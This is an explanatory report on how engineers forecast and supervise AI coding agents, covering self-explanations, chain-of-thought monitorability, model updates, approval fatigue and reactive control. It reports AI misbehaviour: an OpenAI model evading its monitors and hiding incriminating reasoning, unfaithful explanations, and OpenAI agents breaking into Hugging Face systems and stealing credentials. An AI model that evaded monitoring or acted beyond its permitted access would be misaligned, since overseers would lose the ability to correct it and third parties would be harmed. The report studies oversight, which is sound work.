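On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before answering and 84% when it wrote them afterwards. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, the figures were 93% and 91.5%. Reasoning written before an answer was therefore no better a guide to the model's other answers than a justification written afterwards. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), so the engineer can't pick out the useful explanations by how convincing they are.

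These precision figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because people might have guessed nearly as well from the original answer alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, both without and with its explanation. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance.

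The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct guess. An engineer who becomes much more confident without becoming more accurate will take too few precautions.

When Hong and Roth used language models as the forecasters, the gains were much larger, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, a model's guesses matched people's guesses only about 60% of the time. Most of the other evidence comes from models forecasting models, so it may overstate what a human supervisor would gain.

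The largest of these studies is Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of cases such as patients and employees, and asked for a judgment between two options and an explanation. Five forecasting models then predicted the judgment on a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases. Its measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

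gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the forecasters' accuracy with or without the explanation. If they are right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, the gain is 0.3, which means 30% fewer errors. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

But 5–15% of the explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

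Variation between runs accounts for some of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a forecaster who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the measured 36%, so variation explains only about a third of the errors left after the explanation. For Gemma-3-27B, it explains about a seventh. Mayne and colleagues also caution that their measure is an average and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

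In one study, a model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in the gain. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own and each other's behaviour. The tasks and models differ too much for one result to refute the other.

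Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviours that arose naturally in models' replies. An AI investigator flagged a behaviour, then edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It did no better with three tools that read a model's internal activity than it did from the conversation alone. This is discouraging for engineers who hope to find hidden plans by looking inside a model, although the experiment concerned the causes of single replies, not plans for long tasks.

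Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. Training them to write free-form explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Does written reasoning match what the model does?

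Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, so a supervisor could use it as preview. For this to work, the reasoning has to be faithful, meaning it reflects what determines the model's behaviour. A related property, monitorability, is how well an observer who reads the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning by adding cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict what the first would answer without the cue. This raised the second model's score at detecting a cue's influence by 35 points out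 of 100. The training improved predictions by only 2 points when ordinary related questions replaced the cues, and it didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Before training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones. An engineer should therefore be cautious about relying on a good faithfulness score from a test unlike her own tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran their investigation on models that write out their reasoning. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when they could read the reasoning, including unfaithful reasoning that arose without planted cues.

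The reasoning can also contain information that readers miss. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland trained models to forecast another model's behaviour from one example of its reasoning (*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, 2026). On three sets of reasoning problems, these forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text in the ordinary way. The engineer could use such a forecaster without understanding why the agent behaves as it does.

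OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's documentation calls the decrease "substantial" and that OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the trend worried him deeply.

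OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, part of the drop may reflect misbehaviour they missed.

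A supervisor may do better or worse with an agent that misbehaves less but is harder to predict. Suppose an engineer's agent makes two bad changes a week instead of four, and her forecast still flags 10% of good changes. The forecast used to catch 80% of the bad changes. She loses less money than before as long as it now catches at least 58%.

Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing it out as text. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed, fearing that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily worried that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

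### Inferring an aim from the first actions

Even without a plan or an explanation, the engineer can infer the agent's goal from its first actions. Robotics researchers have studied this kind of inference. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement.

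Their mathematical models assume that observers expect a robot to act efficiently. Someone who knows the goal expects an efficient path to it, and someone who sees only the start of a path thinks a goal more likely if that start would be an efficient way to reach it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two objects side by side. A direct reach for the right-hand object is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the other one. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows a more legible alternative, where the arm swings further to the right than necessary so that its target becomes clear sooner.

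Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, and supported their models of how observers make the two inferences. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's movement could stray from the expected one and tested the results on people new to robots. More exaggeration made the movement more legible within the limit, but movements beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

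The engineer usually knows the agent's overall goal because she set it, but she wants to infer which route the agent is taking. Suppose it begins by searching the code for "currency" in 90% of runs, whichever route it then takes. This opening is highly predictable but not at all legible, so her estimate that the agent will edit the payment service stays at 60%. Now suppose it opens the list of currencies first in 9% of the runs that change only the list and 1% of the runs that edit the payment service. When she sees this opening, her estimate should fall to about 14%, low enough to do without the colleague.

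An agent could be easier to follow if it opened the file it expects to change before searching, even if that wasted a little time. The engineer would still see this first action only after the run had begun. That is early enough if the agent starts in the afternoon and the harness holds its changes until night, but not if the harness releases them within minutes.

The inference is also less reliable with an agent than with a robot arm. An agent that decides step by step may act before it has any aim to reveal, although its early actions still affect what it does later. The observer of the arm knows that the target is one of two objects, while the engineer may not have thought of every route the agent could take. If the agent opens the tax module for a reason she hasn't thought of, she will probably mistake this for the start of a route she knows.

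## Plans of a kind the supervisor has not met before

When the agent does something unfamiliar, the engineer interprets it by comparing it with something she knows, such as what the agent did on earlier tasks or what a colleague would be doing if he opened the same file. Epley and colleagues, quoted in *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about general AI, wrote that people use their knowledge of humans, and of themselves, to infer what an unknown agent is like.

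Both comparisons work well with colleagues, because someone who can rebuild the payment service can also correct a spelling mistake on the help pages. AI systems don't reliably follow the human order of difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their capabilities "jagged", because the same systems do very well on hard tests and fail some basic tasks.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

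Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from what they have seen a model do. They asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

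For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The exceptions followed a pattern. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT, a small language model trained on the judgments, ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, each question earns

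y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the score between 0 and 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
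| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. The engineer's threshold is also high, since she releases a change without review only if she is at least 98% sure of it.

Vafa and colleagues explain how a better model can do worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will also give it single-variable ones, which it will get wrong, while the first model's user never asks it for calculus.

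The measured effect is much smaller than this example suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of success on those questions, and Alpaca's 0.392 means roughly 61%. Each score is based on 500 pairs of questions, so the difference may be due to chance. More strikingly, people would have expected all eight models to succeed on the questions they failed. The study also covers only what people infer from a single answer, while the engineer has seen a year of answers.

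### Projecting human difficulty and human choices

Later experiments suggest that more experience may not solve the problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% and people 67%, and ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard. People asked to predict its performance still expected it to fail more often on those problems. Their estimates of its success rate fell with difficulty about half as steeply as estimates for another person.

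Dreyfuss and Raux then had 117 people make 60 decisions each about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and showed them the result every time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

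The engineer has to forecast what the agent will choose as well as whether it will succeed. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make economic decisions and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In one problem, they could bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. Participants bet 32 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, but it bet 12. In a game where each player gains by betraying the other, 57% of participants cooperated. Participants predicted a 51% chance that GPT-4o would cooperate, but the actual figure was 10%.

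In all nine problems that people both decided and predicted, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so more daring people expected GPT-4o to be more daring. People who used AI more often did not predict its choices any better. A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices instead. Their predictions leaned towards their own choices just as much but were substantially more accurate, because other people do resemble them.

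People also carry expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, with a different accuracy in each. People who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating three to four points higher. Within a task they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. An engineer who has watched the agent write good help pages may therefore expect too much of it when it works on the payment service, and be slow to revise that expectation.

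*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less of a problem with errors on easy tasks. The experiment showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but the difference was not significant.

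Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a tool unlike themselves if they can see its pattern clearly, as they do with calculators. If so, the engineer can learn to predict an agent with odd but regular weaknesses, provided those weaknesses stay the same long enough for her to learn them.

### When an update makes the record out of date

The engineer gained her experience with a particular model, and a newer one may behave differently. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) warns that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 did, reasons more, and starts fewer subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of the work. In its launch announcement, Anthropic adds that 4.7 follows instructions literally where earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so old prompts can produce unexpected results. The newsletter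 Every expected that prompts users had spent two months tuning on 4.6 would disappoint them at first.

These changes can make the engineer's forecasts wrong. If the old model took "let customers pay in Swiss francs" to include the invoices, she may have learned to expect edits there, but the new one may leave them alone. An update can also give her less information about the agent's progress. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress messages during long sequences of tool calls than Fable 5, although developers can ask for more.

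Providers don't announce every change. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude versions, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It measured how GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced agents that adapt to its judgments, and found an influence in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of eight identical runs in June under the same version name. It infers a silent update, though from only this one instance.

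Even an update that improves the model overall can make it worse on particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six sets of test questions, looking for a signal that would predict which cases got worse. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and comparisons between the old and new models were best on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked on everything. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found severe losses of earlier abilities after major updates, while minor updates could be more stable. The engineer can therefore trust her old record less after a major update, but she can't tell which entries no longer hold.

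Suppose that tasks about discount codes led the old model into the payment service in 2 of 40 cases, and have led the new one there in 4 of its first 10. If she pools the records, she gets 6 in 50, or 12%. That is below the 15% at which calling a colleague is worthwhile, so she doesn't call him. The new model's record alone suggests 40%. At that rate, not calling him would cost her an average of $500 more per task than calling him.

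*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that companies suspend their agent whenever the provider releases a new version, discard the old baseline, and let the agent resume only after building a new one. This prevents the engineer's mistake but is slow. If discount tasks arrive once a week, ten observations take ten weeks, which is longer than the roughly two months before Opus 4.7 replaced 4.6. Rehearsals on a copy would be quicker, as long as she knows which tasks to rehearse.

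### A better plan or a different aim?

Even with an up-to-date record, the engineer can face a plan unlike any she has seen. The standard example is from the board game Go, which AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators suspected a mistake. DeepMind's researchers later said that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. In the fourth game AlphaGo again played strange moves, but these were errors, and Lee won.

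Suppose the agent proposes sending payments in francs through a second payment company. It may have found a cheaper and more reliable route, or it may be avoiding the existing fraud check, which rejects francs. The engineer would not have thought of the plan in either case, so she can't tell from its strangeness which explanation is right.

The supervisor's best policy depends on how well she can judge unfamiliar plans. Suppose that of ten such plans, six save the company $400 each, three are no better than the usual way, and one does $5,000 of damage. Accepting all ten loses $2,600, and rejecting all ten gains and loses nothing. Reviewing all ten costs $1,000. If she catches the harmful plan 80% of the time and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, the company gains $160 on average. If she catches it 60% of the time and rejects 30% of the good ones, the company loses $1,320 on average, and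 she would do better to reject all ten. But if she can undo the damage for $500, accepting all ten gains $1,900, more than even a perfect review would.

Research on how people judge AI advice gives little reason to assume the better figures. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which users misjudged how far to trust an agent when its plan seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Dreyfuss and Raux cite two studies of professionals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Agarwal and colleagues found that good AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

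People can also be too quick to reject a good adviser. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expecting parents some mistakes made by a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually right. All the wrong answers were equally useless, but in some the chatbot misread the question as a person might, such as by explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. In others it misread the question in a way no person would. After seeing the human-like errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing the stranger ones.

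Self-confidence and earlier experience affect these judgments too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they could outperform the AI departed further from its scores (a modest correlation of 0.34). *Behavior Latticing* (2026) had people rate actions that an agent proposed. One participant thought the actions would help but doubted that the agent could carry them out.

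This evidence mostly concerns advice and answers, so it doesn't show how often the engineer would catch a bad plan. She can do better than judging the plan by how it looks if she finds a test where the two explanations predict different results. If the agent chose the second payment company for its price, it should still choose it when the fraud check accepts francs, but if it was avoiding the check, it probably won't. She can run the task on a copy with and without that change.

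### Why repeated runs don't reveal a new kind of action

Randomness and novelty make forecasting difficult in different ways. The roll of a die is random, but an engineer can list the six possible results and prepare for each. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation may still do something that isn't on the engineer's list when it meets a new obstacle during a task.

Rehearsals measure only the variation among kinds of action that have already occurred. If the agent takes a particular route in 1% of runs, or about two runs a week, there is a 55% chance that even 59 rehearsals will miss it.

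The engineer can estimate the chance that the agent's next run will take a new route by using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent edited the payment service 70 times, the list of currencies 24 times and the tax module three times, and took three other routes once each. The chance of a new route on the next run is about 3%. This estimate helps her decide how much to keep in reserve, but it doesn't identify the new route, so she can't prepare a specific response.

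The method also assumes that the next run comes from the same conditions as the last hundred. Suppose the agent has edited the payment service on every task about money. It may do so whenever a task involves money, or only when the service's code contains the word "currency". Both rules fit all the past runs, and repeating the same tasks a thousand times would not show which one the agent follows. The rules give different forecasts only for a task about money where the word is missing.

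*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. Even if an agent is assumed to be competent and to choose optimally, its observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment. The paper derives bounds on what the agent's beliefs could be, so an observer may be able to rule out some actions without knowing which one the agent will take. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* distinguishes predicting a new case of a kind of action the observer has already seen from predicting across new wordings and subjects. A forecaster's success at the first is weak evidence that it will succeed at the second.

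The engineer therefore learns more about the agent's possible new actions by changing the conditions of a rehearsal than by repeating it. She could run the francs task with the fraud check rejecting francs, with the test server down, or with a misleading comment in the code. Each variation can bring out a kind of action that the ordinary runs never would. But she has to think of the variations herself, and *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) points out that a language model has practically unlimited possible inputs, so any finite set of tests covers only a small part of them.

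## How supervisors fall back on reactive control

Some of the engineer's forecasts will fail, however carefully she varies her rehearsals. One failure does little harm, but if failures continue, she may fall back on reactive control, in which she responds to the latest event and forecasts little or nothing.

### From a lost forecast to the stop button

Suppose the company replaces the model on a Monday. The old model almost never edited the payment service in discount-code tasks, so the engineer releases those tasks in the daytime. The new model edits it in four out of ten, and by Wednesday two of these tasks have stopped card payments at noon.

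Her other forecasts get worse too. They used to flag 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones, and now they flag 30% of each. If a review takes her half an hour, and tracing and repairing a fault takes three hours, her working week changes like this:

| Hours per week | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the queue and planning | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing flagged changes | 11.4 | 30 |
| Tracing and repairing faults | 2.4 | 8.4 |
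| Total | 18.8 | 43.4 |

The supervisor works forty hours a week, so she has to drop something. She stops planning the month, then the week, because nobody is waiting for her to read next month's queue. She would do better to drop the reviews, because her flags are now worthless. That would leave her with four faults a week, or 12 hours' work. But she couldn't use the free time to prepare for particular tasks, because she no longer knows which ones need it.

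The engineer now watches changes as they go live, and when an alarm sounds she suspects the newest one. This works only if faults show up quickly. If changes go live at random, one every twelve minutes on average, and a fault takes ten minutes to appear, there is a 43% chance that the change that caused it is still the newest. If the fault takes an hour to appear, the chance is below 1%, and an engineer who reverses the newest change will almost certainly reverse the wrong one.

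Most of her other precautions depend on a forecast. She copies a table because she expects the agent to alter it, and calls a colleague because she expects trouble with payments. She can stop the agent whatever it does, so stopping it becomes her main response. This also halts harmless work and can leave a job half done. If the agent is converting a million customer records to a new format, stopping it midway leaves some records in each format, and the payment service may be able to read only one format.

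The decline can reinforce itself. Stanton and colleagues explain that in Hollnagel's model, a correct action brings the goal nearer, so the person feels there is more time and regains some control. A wrong action by someone in the scrambled mode uses up time and adds to the panic. If the engineer reverses a change that didn't cause the failure, payments keep failing and she has also undone something customers needed.

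### A test in a simulated gas network

Hollnagel's model predicts that people move through the control modes one step at a time. In Stanton and colleagues' experiment, 24 teams of four ran a simulated gas network, with each member in charge of one area. Gas flowed in at a constant rate, but customers could change their demand at any moment, and the team learned of a change only after it had happened. The team could then use stored gas or change the inflow. Changing the total inflow carried heavy financial penalties, so the best solutions required the four members to coordinate. Each team trained for an hour and then ran the network for about an hour.

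The table counts the moves between modes in the minute-by-minute coding of the tapes. A move down is one towards less planning.

| Modes the team moved between | Moves down | Moves back up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic, skipping tactical | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled, skipping opportunistic | 3 | 0 |

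Only five of the 280 moves skipped a mode. Three of these went straight from tactical to scrambled, which Stanton and colleagues say the model sometimes allows. If teams leaving the tactical mode had chosen their next mode in proportion to how often teams entered each one, about 24 of their 95 moves would have gone straight to scrambled, instead of three.

Teams moved to a higher control mode about as often as they moved to a lower one, except that they left the strategic mode 19 times and returned to it only five times. They may have begun with a long-term plan and seldom returned to one once demand started to change.

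The coding is the weak point. The two coders' agreement is given as a rank correlation, which measures only whether their ratings rise and fall together, so it could be high even if one coder placed nearly every minute one mode lower than the other did. Both coders also knew the scheme, and if they tended to put unclear minutes in a middle mode, they would have produced some of the predicted order themselves.

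The time that teams spent in each mode depended on their location and their display. Half the teams worked in one room, and half worked apart and talked by telephone and video. Half saw a three-dimensional picture of the network, and the others saw a six-sided shape that became more distorted the further the predicted end-of-day state was from the ideal. Each of the four conditions had six teams.

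| Mode | Teams that spent more time in it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Both groups in one room | Separated teams with the six-sided shape |
| Opportunistic | Separated teams with the six-sided shape | Separated teams with the picture |
| Scrambled | Separated teams with the picture | Both groups in one room |

These differences were large. In every comparison, at least 33 of the 36 possible pairings of teams went in the direction shown. Stanton and colleagues found no significant differences in the time spent in strategic mode.

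The six-sided shape was a forecast, but the separated teams who had it were often reactive. They planned little and acted when the shape became badly distorted. The best team had the same display but sat together, and it planned and reviewed its work constantly. A forecast may therefore be of little help to a supervisor who has nobody to discuss it with, though Stanton and colleagues did not test this separately.

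### Does unpredictability cause reactive control?

The gas experiment cannot answer this because it varied distance and display, while every team faced the same kind of surprise. But predictability can't be the only influence, because the teams in one room kept more tactical control than some of the separated teams even though their customers were no easier to predict.

The link between unpredictability and reactive control is partly a matter of definition. Stanton and colleagues describe scrambled control as "characterised by a completely unpredictable situation", and they define opportunistic control partly by a lack of knowledge. If scrambled control is unpredictable by definition, no observation could contradict the claim that unpredictability leads to it. Similarly, a supervisor who stops forecasting has by definition left the strategic mode.

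The claim that a supervisor who can't predict individual tasks will stop planning could also turn out to be false, since she might plan more. The engineer could respond to the new model by copying every table each night, booking a colleague for the whole month and moving the payments project away from the autumn sale. She would then be in strategic mode with an agent whose next action she can't predict.

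Researchers could test the claim by giving half the supervisors an agent that makes mistakes at random and the other half an agent that makes equally many in a regular pattern. The supervisors would write down their forecasts before each run, which would measure predictability separately from their behaviour. Coders who didn't know which agent each supervisor had would then judge how far ahead that supervisor had acted.

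How a team is organised also matters. Stanton and colleagues cite an earlier field study of control rooms by Stanton and Ashleigh, in which teams with a hierarchy spent more of their time responding to the system in real time than teams without one.

### What supervisors of AI agents do

Researchers have recorded what supervisors of AI agents check and when they step in, but have not sorted them into control modes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

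The first twelve participants ran three tasks at once. The agent and its supervisor together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many people checked only the final answer, or looked at the steps only if the answer seemed odd. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

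In the second experiment, participants judged finished work using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable.

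The third experiment compared the usual display with a new one built around such a list.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With only twelve people, the differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance, and the difference in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. But all these participants had the whole record and about five minutes to study it. An engineer who falls back on inspecting finished changes has twelve minutes for each one if she does nothing else, and she shouldn't expect to catch every error.

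People who approve an agent's actions one at a time seem to do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

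Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than the engineer would. Still, that alone does not easily explain the decline within a session. By the fiftieth request, a tester probably expects the next one to be harmless. This is also a forecast, and it is nearly always right, but it ignores what the command contains.

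According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

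Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a move from checking beforehand to relying on feedback. It could be a loss of control, or what skilled supervisors do once they know which moments matter. We can't tell which from the interruption rates, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The long-standing users are also the ones who chose to stay, and they may give the agent different work than newer users do.

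The reasons for interruptions are more informative. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, of which 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. A correction may come after a mistake or just before one, so even these figures don't show how many users were anticipating mistakes.

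People are also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's interface for software developers, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

The engineer lost the ability to predict the agent because the agent changed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervisors also lose this ability because "oversight degrades the overseer".

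They argue that a person who uses an agent begins to approve its work by habit, because she has her own job to do and the agent produces material faster than she can read. Because she no longer does the work herself, she loses track of its current state and gradually loses the skill to judge it. She is then least able to step in when it is most necessary, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. If developers train the next model on such approvals, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even more likely.

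This is a position paper without new data. It relies on studies of other kinds of automation, experiments with people who write or make decisions with AI, and developers' own accounts of boredom. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about habit, but it took place within single sessions, so it can't show whether skill declines over months.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. The second point is the stronger one for the engineer, who may get a new model every few months. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations would help, but point out that reading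 them takes attention that tired supervisors lack, and that they can make people trust an agent too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third experiment gives some support to the concern about excessive trust.

Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would keep a supervisor forecasting. She could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without the agent, and take turns with colleagues. The company could also plant known errors in the agent's output to check whether she still catches them. They don't test these measures, and they acknowledge that monitoring supervisors in this way is workplace surveillance.

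### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Feedback can arrive late even at a company that expects trouble, as it did at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during tests of their hacking ability.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that later led to the intrusion emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
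| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected OpenAI |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems and starts cancelling the stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel others, hears that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are one |
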